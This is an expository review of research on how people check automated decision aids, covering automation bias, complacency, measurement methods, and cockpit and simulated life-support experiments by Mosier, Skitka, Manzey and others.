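# How people gather and check information when they use automated decision aids

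## What people can check when an automated aid gives advice, and how checking is measured

An automated decision aid is a computer system that gives a person an alert, diagnosis, score, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Airline pilots, control room operators, radiologists, recruiters and people who use AI search engines all work with such aids. A good aid is right far more often than it is wrong. When it is wrong, the outcome depends heavily on whether the person looks at anything besides its output. Psychologists and engineers have studied this checking since the early 1980s, at first mainly in aviation.

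When a doctor is about to prescribe a drug, a message on the screen may warn that the dose is too high for a patient with weak kidneys. The doctor can decide on the basis of the warning alone or check further. Some systems also display a confidence level or a line of explanation, such as the laboratory value that triggered the alert. The doctor can look at the raw data, in this case the patient's kidney tests over the past months and the list of other medicines. The doctor can also consult sources outside the system, such as a drug handbook or a pharmacist.

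Information seeking is the choice of what to look at, in what order, and when to stop, before deciding. Verification is the part of information seeking that tests the aid's output against other evidence. A doctor who reads the explanation for an alert is seeking information but has not yet verified anything, because the explanation comes from the same system and may contain the same mistake. Opening the kidney test counts as verification if the doctor wants to know whether the alert is right, but not if the doctor has already accepted the alert and is working out a lower dose. An observer would have trouble telling these two cases apart.

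*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, defines two kinds of mistake that can follow from relying on an aid. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, no alert appears, and a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose chart records an allergy. A commission error occurs when a person acts on output that is wrong. For example, a doctor halves a correct dose because a kidney alert was based on another patient's blood test.

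### Failure to monitor, and advice as a shortcut

One of two lines of research on this problem began with people who supervise machines. In 1981 the aviation researcher Earl Wiener suggested that operators might become complacent because modern automation fails so seldom. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, describe a 1993 experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues based on this idea. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks within limits, while a computer monitored four engine gauges. The computer usually reset a gauge that showed an abnormal value. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to step in. Participants whose computer had a constant, high success rate missed the most failures, and Bagheri and Jamieson got the same result when they repeated the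 study.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) point out in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that the computer's reliability made this difference when participants had to divide their visual attention between the gauges and manual tasks, but not when they had only the gauges to watch. This suggests that the effect was not simply laziness.

The other route began with the psychology of judgement. People save effort by using rules of thumb, and an aid's output can serve as one. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave the standard definition of automation bias in 1998, describing it as errors that come from using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Under that definition, the bias can be seen only when the aid is wrong. Because people have the same habit when the aid is right, automation bias is better defined as using an aid's output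 instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, whether or not an error results.

Parasuraman and Manzey brought the two lines of research together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that explains both by how people allocate attention. However, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a later review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with a single task, such as reading a scan or an electrocardiogram, so competition for attention cannot be the whole explanation in those cases.

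Jovchevski and colleagues also divide automation bias according to what the person knew. In the weak form, people rely on the aid's advice, or on the absence of advice, without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know about that evidence and follow the aid anyway. The two forms probably need different remedies. Making the kidney test easier to open might help a doctor who never opened it, but it would not help one who read the result and trusted the computer more.

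### What each measure records

The easiest thing to count is how often people agree with the aid, but agreement doesn't show whether they checked its advice. A doctor who accepts an alert at a glance leaves the same record as one who accepts it after reading three months of kidney tests. Errors are somewhat more informative, but they don't show why people made them. In one of Skitka's experiments, participants followed wrong directives on an average of 3.92 out of six occasions, although accurate gauges and a map were on the same screen. Skitka scored the buttons they pressed, which would not distinguish a participant who never looked at the gauges from one who saw the contradiction and chose to follow the computer.

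Researchers often record what people check by hiding the evidence and logging each click that uncovers a piece of it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) did this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Participants clicked on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to confirm or refute most of the aid's diagnoses, so the researchers could calculate a verification score by comparing the readings a participant had opened with those the case required.

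Clicking takes more effort than glancing, so people may check less in an experiment that measures checking by clicks than they would with everything in view. The click log also shows only that a reading was open. Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can make commission errors in three ways: by leaving some of the evidence unopened, by opening it and discounting it, or by opening it without taking it in. In a click log, the third looks the same as a careful check.

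Eye tracking captures more natural behaviour because nothing needs to be hidden. Bagheri and Jamieson recorded participants' gaze 30 times a second and sorted the results by screen area, with one area for each task. With medical images, researchers can also calculate coverage, the share of the image within a set distance of any point where the eye rested (a fixation). But an eye tracker records only where people look, not what they understand from looking. Merritt and colleagues mention two attempts to reduce complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen. Both failed, which suggests that people can have something in front of their eyes without attending to it. Eye trackers can also miss things people did notice, because people see some changes in their peripheral vision.

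Outside the laboratory, researchers often depend on records that computers keep anyway. Hospital software may log how long a drug reference stayed open, but a long time could mean careful reading or a phone call with the page left on the screen, and a short time could mean that an experienced prescriber knew which line to find. The log also doesn't record when a doctor asks a colleague. Search engines and browsers record queries and page visits, with similar gaps. A person can read the answer on the results page without opening any of the results, or switch to a phone that the researchers don't track. A further query after an AI answer may be a check of that answer or just the next question.

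In some laboratory games, participants must pay for each extra piece of information out of money they would otherwise keep. Paying is unusually clear evidence that someone wanted the information. However, the amount of checking then depends on the price the experimenter chose, and a person who refuses to pay 20 cents for a fact might well have looked at it if it had been free.

Researchers can also ask people how much they trust an aid. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews the many ways of measuring trust in automated systems and sorts them into self-report, behavioural and physiological measures. It treats trust as an attitude that nobody can observe directly, and separates it from the act of relying on a machine. Questionnaires measure the attitude, which can differ from how much people actually check. Skitka's participants underestimated their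 aid, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still missed events when it did not announce them.

Questions about checking measure it more directly than questions about trust. An older scale of people's tendency toward complacency asked about trust, for example whether they felt safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues wrote new items about monitoring under a heavy workload and tested them on 475 people online. Answers to these items predicted how often respondents said they would monitor a machine in imagined situations, with a correlation of 0.42 in absolute value. But both measures were self-reported, and Merritt and colleagues suggest eye tracking as a stronger test for future work.

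### Less than before, or less than enough

Researchers need a point of comparison to interpret even a perfect record of what people looked at. One possible comparison is with an unaided baseline, which is how much people look at when they do the same task without the aid. Another is with the necessary information, which is the smallest set of items that would show whether the aid is right in a given case. Studies often merge these two comparisons, although they can give different results.

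In an invented example, two clinics install the kidney alert. To tell whether an alert is right, doctors need to check the latest kidney test and the dose limit in the drug handbook. In the first clinic, doctors used to open six items before prescribing. With the alert they open three, which always include the test and the handbook, so they still check everything the case requires. In the second clinic, doctors open only the list of current medicines, as they did before the alert, so they never see the evidence that would expose a false alert. A researcher who only compared how many items doctors opened with and without the alert would find a problem in the first clinic and none in the second, while one who only checked whether doctors opened the necessary items would find the reverse.

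Skitka's comparison of aided and unaided people shows why a baseline is useful. Eighty students worked through simulated flights with 100 events in all, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and had to respond to each by pressing the right button. Half of them had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the computer could be wrong and that their other instruments could not. The computer did not announce six of the events. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and unaided students missed 0.18, with any button press counted as noticing the event. Without the unaided group, one might have blamed the misses on a dull or difficult task. The baseline also shows that the aid helped overall, since aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses across all 100 events and unaided students averaged 83.68. The aided students probably missed more of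 the six events because they looked at their instruments less, but Skitka compared only responses and did not measure looking.

Both comparisons have problems. An unaided person has to find an answer, while an aided person already has a candidate and may only need to test it. We should therefore expect aided people to look at somewhat less information, and this does no harm. A list of necessary items depends on the judgment of whoever wrote it, and two specialists might write different lists for the same patient. In a simulated space capsule, the designers know which readings reveal which fault, but even there Manzey and colleagues note that the most complex faults also require the operator to intervene in the system.

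### When it is reasonable not to look

Checking takes time, effort or money, which together make up the verification cost. Suppose a proper check of the kidney alert takes two minutes and the alert is wrong once in 200 cases. The doctor then spends an average of 400 minutes on checks for each false alert found. If the alert were wrong once in ten cases, the figure would be 20 minutes. Whether 400 minutes is too much depends on the harm that following a false alert could do. It probably is too much if the alert would stop a heartburn remedy, but it may not be if the alert would stop a drug that keeps a patient from rejecting a transplant. As an aid becomes more reliable, some checks are no longer worth doing, and it is not a mistake to drop them.

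In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this point to criticize research on complacency. Experimenters had mostly inferred complacency from missed failures, but a person with several tasks has to divide attention among them, and will miss some signals even with the best possible division. If other duties leave room for one glance at a gauge every 20 seconds, and a fault lasts ten seconds, the person will miss about half the faults even when looking as often as those duties allow. Complacency means not looking often enough, so Moray and Inagaki argued that nobody can demonstrate it without first working out how often a person should look. Moray later called people who look less often than the optimum complacent, those who look more often sceptical, and those who match it "eutactic". Complacency is best defined as checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires.

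Bagheri and Jamieson calculated such an optimum for the flight simulation with the four gauges. They assumed that people can look at only one of the three displays (gauges, steering and fuel) at a time, and can make at most one look per second in total. Each task has a penalty that falls from 1, if the person never looks at its display, to 0, if the person looks every second. For the gauges, the penalty is the share of automation failures missed; for steering and fuel, it is the share of time outside the permitted limits. To estimate the penalties between those end points, the researchers ran trials in which people looked at a single display to the beat of a metronome. The strategy with the smallest total penalty was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

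They then compared this with the recorded eye movements of 24 people over twelve ten-minute blocks. Participants with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges less than the other groups did, and their monitoring was significantly worse than the optimum, which is complacency by the definition just given. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded otherwise, because this group began to monitor more efficiently after the third block and resembled the others by the eighth, whereas complacency is supposed to deepen with long exposure to a reliable machine. Their objection works only if complacency must, by definition, worsen over time. Otherwise, the group was complacent while its monitoring fell short, even though it later improved. Their case on method is stronger, because the group's detection rate stayed low throughout, so counting only missed failures would not have revealed the recovery.

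The calculated optimum assumes evenly spaced looks and eyes that never leave the screen, and Bagheri and Jamieson offer it as a reference point, not a target. It was almost identical for the more and the less reliable automation, which seems to contradict the argument about cost but follows from how they defined cost. Each block contained 16 faults, of which the more reliable computer left two uncorrected and the less reliable one seven. The model counts the share of these failures that a person misses, so missing two out of two counts as much as missing seven out of seven. Under a standard that counted each missed failure separately, the optimum would be fewer looks at the more reliable machine. Two careful researchers could therefore judge the same eye movements differently if they weighed misses differently.

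Researchers also disagree about blame. Jovchevski and colleagues think it is plausibly negligent not to consult easily available evidence, though they exempt errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, object that the word "complacency" serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be at fault. The gauge task gives their objection some support. The display gave no sign that a failure was about to happen, so people with the more reliable computer had to look just as often as the others to catch everything, and they found nothing far more often. Bagheri and Jamieson even doubted that the task needed automating, since a person who looked at the gauges at the optimal rate would have caught almost all the faults without the computer.

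## Airline pilots and automated alerts in flight simulators

By the 1990s many airliners had a "glass cockpit", in which screens had replaced most of the separate dials. A computer monitored the engines and other systems and displayed a message when something seemed wrong. Pilots could check the message against the engine readings, and sometimes against the smell of smoke or an unusual sound.

Kathleen Mosier studied how pilots use such messages at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. She had worked as a flight attendant, and she recalls in her Human Factors and Ergonomics Society *Fellow Profile* that an internship at Ames brought her into the field. Her colleague Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, drew on research about groups, which found that people often put in less effort when they share a task and tend to defer to authority. According to Aviation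 Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a computer might have both effects because people may treat it as a member of the team and assume that it is smarter than they are.

Mosier had seen signs of the problem in an experiment published with Palmer and Degani in 1992. Skitka writes that crews in a full flight simulator had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged and needed to be shut down, when automatic monitoring pointed to one and the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Aviation Today reports, apparently from the same experiment, that 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. The equipment evidently changed the decision, but these figures don't show what the crews looked at.

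### A false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional glass-cockpit pilots fly simulated trips with planted failures that could lead to both omission and commission errors.

The best-known of these failures was a false engine fire. The pilots were flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400 when the alerting system displayed a message that an engine was on fire. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire, none of which confirmed the message. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

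In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots who had shut down the engine wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew what a proper check required, but had acted without one or despite its result. Their answers count against the defence that an unnecessary shutdown is a smaller mistake than ignoring a real fire.

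Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that many pilots later justified the shutdown by recalling several indicators that had confirmed the fire, though those indicators had not been present. Mosier and her colleagues called this phantom memory, and they found it again in a later experiment with two-person crews, published in 2001. She explains that experience leads pilots to see what they expect to see. The signs of a real fire usually occur together, so a pilot who has accepted one of them may fill in the rest.

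The false memories don't show what the pilots actually did. Some may have glanced at the other indicators and misread them. Others may never have looked, and supplied the details only when asked for reasons. In either case, a researcher who relied on interviews would have concluded that these pilots had checked the warning carefully and found it correct.

### Students with and without an aid

Aviation Today describes Skitka's first student experiment as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Students who had the computer's help missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students who worked without it, even though checking would have taken little effort.

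Each student completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. The computer's messages appeared at the top left of the screen, with the four gauges directly below them. At the top right was a tracking task, in which the student used a joystick to keep two symbols aligned, and at the bottom right was a map showing the points the aircraft had to pass. A gauge that entered its red zone stayed there for ten seconds unless the student responded. A student therefore only had to glance down from a message about a gauge to check it. The main drawback was that this briefly took attention away from the joystick, which needed constant correction.

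The computer handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. On these, aided students made an average of 83.03 correct responses and unaided students 71.85. Nearly half of the aided students followed at least five of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. (Skitka writes in her discussion that aided students were 65% accurate on the six silent events, which the computer did not announce, but the average number of misses she reports implies 59%.)

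Unaided students missed only 3% of the silent events, but they were probably less watchful than this suggests. They responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events, which looked the same to them as the six silent events that the computer would have missed. The difference probably comes from the scoring, which required the right button for an ordinary event but counted any button as noticing a silent one. Skitka applied this lenient rule to both groups, so it does not explain why aided students missed so many more silent events.

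After the flights, Skitka asked the aided students what they thought of the computer. Those who agreed that it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Students who gave higher estimates of how often the computer issued wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds (−0.35 and −0.44). Skitka's text says that the students who found the computer most reliable made the fewest errors, but the negative correlations in her table imply the opposite.

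The students' answers don't show that distrust makes people check, because they answered these questions at the end. Someone who had been checking the gauges would have caught more of the computer's mistakes, and so would have made fewer errors and had a lower opinion of the computer.

### Attempts to make people check

Skitka's second experiment tested three remedies at once. She recruited 144 students. Of these, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and worked through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the computer.

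The third remedy was training. The researchers told one group, as in the first experiment, that they could check the computer's instructions against the gauges and map. They told the other two groups that they must check them. For one of these two groups, they also explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and advised on how to avoid them.

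Only the explanation of automation bias made a measurable difference. Students who had learned only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had to check followed 3.31, and those who had also learned about automation bias followed 2.59. This last group did significantly better than both of the others, and its error rate was about a third lower than the first group's, but it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Neither the on-screen prompt nor the second crew member had a detectable effect.

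No remedy reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One likely reason is that a wrong instruction can prompt people to check the gauges, but when the computer gives no message, they would have to keep scanning throughout the flight. Participants trained on automation bias were told to do this, but constant scanning is much harder to keep up than checking after a message.

The students flew immediately after the training, so its success doesn't show whether the effect would last through months of airline flights in which the computer is nearly always right. The failures are also uncertain, because the number of commission errors varied widely between participants (standard deviation 1.88). With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, Skitka could easily have missed a benefit of half an error per session from a second crew member, though the results are stronger evidence against a large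 benefit.

Even so, it is surprising that a second crew member helped so little. If two people monitored independently and each missed 40% of the silent events, both would miss the same event only 16% of the time. People who share a task do not usually work that independently. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen when working in groups of three as when working alone. In *Automation bias and errors*, the published version of the crew comparison, Skitka (2000) connects overreliance on computers with a general human tendency to take "the road of least cognitive effort". Relying on a colleague can save effort in the same way. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, so they were often looking at a sheet of paper.

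In a companion experiment at Ames, professional pilots in two-person crews made the same kinds of error. No pilots flew alone for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether a lone pilot would have done worse.

Accountability looked more promising at first. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check that it was working correctly and made significantly fewer errors. Few other results from the cockpit experiments cover both checking and its consequences.

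However, the experimenters had not managed to produce this feeling of accountability. Mosier and colleagues reported in 1998 that assigning accountability to some pilots had no significant effect on performance. The difference appeared only when the researchers later grouped pilots by how accountable they said they felt. A conscientious pilot may both feel responsible for the automation and check it often, without the feeling causing the checking. Mosier later concluded that accountability encourages more analytical thinking, but this kind of comparison is not enough to support that conclusion.

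*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides better evidence from students, who made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots may have responded less because they already consider themselves responsible for everything that happens on the flight, so an experimenter's instruction would add little.

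### Advice that named the problem and advice that named the response

The fire warning identified the problem, and pilots had to decide how to respond. Some aids also recommend a response. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two kinds in a 2001 experiment on in-flight icing.

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the smaller horizontal surface at the back. Ice on either can cause a loss of control, but the remedies are nearly opposite. If ice makes the wings stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If it makes the tailplane stall, the pilot should usually pull the nose up and retract the flaps. A pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can make the situation worse.

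As Manzey and colleagues summarize the experiment, one aid showed pilots only whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, while the other also recommended a response. In a baseline condition, pilots handled the ice without an aid. Pilots with either aid made considerably more correct decisions than the baseline when the aid was right, but did worse than the baseline when it was wrong. This was mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The difference in performance between correct and incorrect advice was larger with the aid that recommended a response.

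Pilots who know only where the ice is must still work out how to respond, and in doing so they may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as the diagnosis implies. Pilots given a recommended response can skip that step. This explanation is plausible but goes beyond what Sarter and Schroeder measured. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result by Rovira and colleagues from a command and control task, where wrong advice was most harmful when the aid recommended a specific best decision.

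Pilots in the icing experiment could feel the evidence that contradicted the aid without opening a page or looking at a gauge, so a failure to look cannot be the main reason they followed bad advice. They must have either trusted the aid more than what they felt or been too occupied with the advice to notice the physical evidence.

### Whether the participants had looked

Skitka's student experiments recorded only button presses, so she had to infer whether participants had looked at the gauges. This inference is fairly safe for omission errors, because a student who noticed a gauge in the red had every reason to press a button, and one who didn't press probably hadn't seen it. Commission errors are harder to interpret.

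Skitka wrote scenarios that gave people both sources directly, to find out whether students had missed the contradiction or discounted it. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying an airliner and heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose an engine 18 times, and each time Skitka varied the reliability of the computer, the reliability of the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport. She scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

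The students' average was 0.01; it would have been well above zero if they had been discounting the gauges. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether or not it was the computer. In a second scenario, 69 other students had to decide whether to stop a car when its computer and its gauges disagreed about the engine, and the average was −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in her simulator had followed wrong instructions because they failed to check the gauges.

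Students differed somewhat in which source they favoured, which the averages don't show. In the airliner scenario, individual scores clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, equivalent to following one source in 12 of the 18 choices. Some students leaned toward the computer even with the gauge readings in front of them, and roughly as many leaned the other way. Students who scored as more closed-minded on a personality test were somewhat more likely to favour the computer, with a correlation of 0.26.

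A more serious problem is that the scenarios differed from the simulator in more ways than the one Skitka wanted to test. They gave the reliability of each source as a percentage, and nobody had to steer with a joystick while deciding. Her students could weigh a computer against a gauge sensibly when given the facts, but they might not have done so as well in the middle of a flight, even if they had looked at the gauge. The scenarios also cannot show when a person looks at the gauge but does not register what it means.

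Mosier recounts the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. Investigators believed that the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the entry "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft flew into a mountain several miles short of the airport. The settings for the two descents look similar, so a pilot could look at the panel and see nothing wrong. Mosier argues that displays that seem easy to read at a glance encourage this kind of error, because the same number can mean different things in different modes.

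In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007) directly measured how much information pilots sought. They gave 93 pilots from regional airlines six scenarios, and the pilots called up information until they were ready to give a diagnosis and a decision. The first piece of information sometimes came from an automated system and sometimes from elsewhere. The researchers were surprised to find that the source made no difference to how much the pilots searched, how accurate their diagnoses were, or anything else they measured. The experiment therefore did not support the idea that automation makes people search less.

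This is the closest the cockpit research comes to testing whether automation makes people look for less information, and it counts against the simplest version of that idea. But it contradicts the other experiments less than it may seem to, because the pilots' whole task was to search for information, whereas Skitka's students had to do so while steering. Pilots are also less tempted to stop looking when they get an initial cue than when they get an instruction they can simply carry out.

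Time pressure had a much clearer effect. Pilots in a hurry searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. When information conflicted, pilots generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more often, but the conflict also made the harm from time pressure worse. Pilots who were more confident in their diagnoses had looked at less information and were no more likely to be right.

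## Operators of a simulated life-support system, recorded click by click

The flight experiments mostly recorded what people decided, not what they looked at. Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and his colleagues recorded both while engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule in a computer program called AutoCAMS. Hockey and colleagues had developed the original version to study how stress affects people doing complex work.

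### The spacecraft and its hidden readings

The life-support system has five parts, which control oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. They run by themselves until something breaks, for example when a valve sticks open or a sensor fails. A red alarm light then comes on, and a clock starts counting the seconds. The operator has to identify the fault and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected part by hand. The light turns green if the repair was correct. Otherwise it stays red, and the operator keeps controlling the part by hand until a correct repair is complete.

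An automated aid can take over the first step by displaying a diagnosis as soon as the alarm comes on. The operator can check the diagnosis against the tank levels, the gas flows and graphs of the past few minutes. Each of these is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then it stays visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the operator must also write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a "communication link" icon as quickly as possible whenever it appears, about twice a minute.

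The verification score is the share of the necessary readings that the operator opens between the alarm and deciding whether to accept the diagnosis. In an invented example, the aid diagnoses a blocked nitrogen valve, and three readings would distinguish this fault from similar ones: the nitrogen tank, the nitrogen flow and the pressure graph. An operator who opens the tank, the flow and the oxygen graph before ordering the repair scores two out of three, or 67%. The oxygen graph doesn't count because it is irrelevant to this fault, and the pressure graph wouldn't count if the operator opened it only after ordering the repair. If the pressure graph was the only reading that contradicted the aid, the operator could not have caught the mistake before ordering the repair, despite scoring 67%.

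For the most complex faults, the operator must open two readings and then make two adjustments to see how the system responds. Someone who opens both readings but adjusts nothing completes half of the check.

### Training that included failures

The Berlin researchers first asked whether people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. In an experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, some participants received false diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that the first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often between alarms, when the aid displayed nothing.

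Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid gave no alarm when a fault occurred. They analysed data from 23 students, all of whom had heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid detected all ten faults for about half of the students. For the rest, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure afterwards that they knew about both misses.

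The main session lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the last. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, students who had experienced missed alarms in training opened about 19 readings a minute, and the others opened about 14. Of the students without that experience, 80% missed the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those with it. For the thirteenth fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students without the experience had apparently learned as much from one missed alarm during the session as the others had learned in training.

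This extra vigilance did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking them, and 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. The students who accepted it had watched the system no less closely between alarms than those who rejected it. Complacency in this task therefore looks more like a habit specific to one function of a machine than general carelessness.

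Bahner and colleagues relate this to Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance in simple warning systems. People comply when they act on a warning, and they rely on the system when they take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. In these two experiments, experiencing one kind of failure changed only the matching behaviour. Muir and Moray, in contrast, had found that distrust spreads from one function of a system to the others. Bahner and colleagues had about a dozen students in each group, so they could have missed a modest spread of distrust. If their result holds, though, operators need to experience a failure of every function they are supposed to check.

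Students who checked less were more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Those who accepted it had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who rejected it. But a fifth of those who accepted it had opened all the readings needed to tell that it was wrong.

### How checking changed over a longer session

In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues observed 56 students. On the first day, the students learned to diagnose every possible fault by hand and passed a test. On the second day, they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six ordinary faults in each. One group of 14 never had an aid. The other three groups had one in the second, third and fourth blocks. The simplest version only named the fault, the next also listed what to do about it, and the most automated version took those steps itself once the student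 confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters warned all the aided students to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

On average, the students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall significantly over the three blocks. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as learning, because the students came to know which readings would settle the question and skipped the rest. A researcher who counted every useful reading would have interpreted the same clicks as growing complacency. The 93.5% is also not comparable with the 60% from the earlier experiment, which used the broader standard of relevant readings.

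The share of checks that were complete may be lower than the 93.5% average. If a check has four steps and an operator carries out each with a probability of 0.93, independently of the others, the operator completes all four only about 75% of the time. A few less careful students probably made a disproportionate share of the omissions, which would make complete checks more common than that.

Checks became less complete as they became harder. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a fault required only two readings, 93.1% when it required three or four, and 91.1% when it also required adjustments to the system. On these hardest faults, students with the most automated aid completed significantly fewer steps than the other aided students. Most of them opened the readings but tended to leave out the adjustments. Their aid made all such adjustments during repairs, so they may have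 stopped seeing adjustments as their job. But adjusting the system and waiting for a response also takes longer than clicking on a gauge, so effort could explain the result equally well.

Students with the most automated aid also decided faster. They ordered the correct repair an average of 20.9 seconds after the alarm, while the other aided groups took more than 28 seconds. All three aids supplied the same diagnosis, but with the most automated one, a single confirmation started the whole repair, which may have tempted students to confirm early.

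Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier experiment with nearly the same task. Their most automated aid waited for a fixed time and then acted unless the operator vetoed it, so the operator gained nothing by deciding quickly. People who used it spent more time cross-checking than people with a less automated aid. Manzey and colleagues caution that strong practice effects and differences in time pressure make this result hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that designers might get people to check more by removing the reward for deciding quickly.

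### The first wrong diagnosis

At the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The aids differed in how much they automated, but the type of aid made no significant difference. In the icing experiment with pilots, by contrast, advice that named a response did the most harm.

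Until then the aid had clearly helped. Aided students diagnosed almost all of the ordinary faults correctly at the first attempt, and unaided students about 91% of them. Over all 19 faults in the three blocks, including the one the aid got wrong, these rates work out to about 18.6 correct diagnoses with the aid and 17.3 without it.

When the aid was no longer available in the fifth block, the aided students diagnosed faults as accurately as they had in the first block, and faster, so they had not forgotten how. Overload is not an obvious explanation either, because students reported less workload with an aid than without one, and those with the most automated aid immediately became better at recording the carbon dioxide level on time. The aid had evidently freed some of their attention, but many of them did not use that attention to examine the diagnosis.

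Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so failure to open the readings accounts for only the other seven errors. Students who followed the diagnosis did not open a significantly smaller share of the necessary readings than students who rejected it.

The two groups differed in how long they spent on each reading, but only when the aid was wrong. The students who caught the mistake then slowed down sharply, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the second group went on making the required clicks without paying attention to the readings. If these students had noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway, they would presumably have hesitated.

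The timing doesn't explain why some students noticed the problem. Anyone who sees an unexpected value is likely to stop and think about it, so the longer times may be a result of noticing rather than its cause. The comparison also includes the seven students who had not finished checking, some of whom may never have opened a reading with an unexpected value. Manzey and colleagues did not consider their data conclusive, so they ran another experiment.

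### One failure at the start of a session

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported this experiment with 88 students, which is also the second experiment in the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues. Both papers report 65 men and 23 women, identical test statistics and the same table of errors, so their results count as evidence only once.

All 88 students had the most automated aid. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Every student received a wrong diagnosis at the end, after either five or 20 correct ones. The experimenters had told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks, but the session ended after one block or four, so nobody could guess when the last fault was coming.

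Reichenbach and colleagues expected each correct diagnosis to raise people's trust and make checking seem less necessary. People would then skip more checks, since skipping one usually has no bad consequences. The researchers expected a failure to have the opposite effect, and a stronger one.

The results support the second process much better than the first. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the other students. The difference lasted for all four blocks. At the end, two of the 44 students with an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 without one (20.4%). These numbers are small, and one more error in the early-failure group would have made the difference non-significant by the same statistical test. However, the result agrees with what happened after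 training with false diagnoses.

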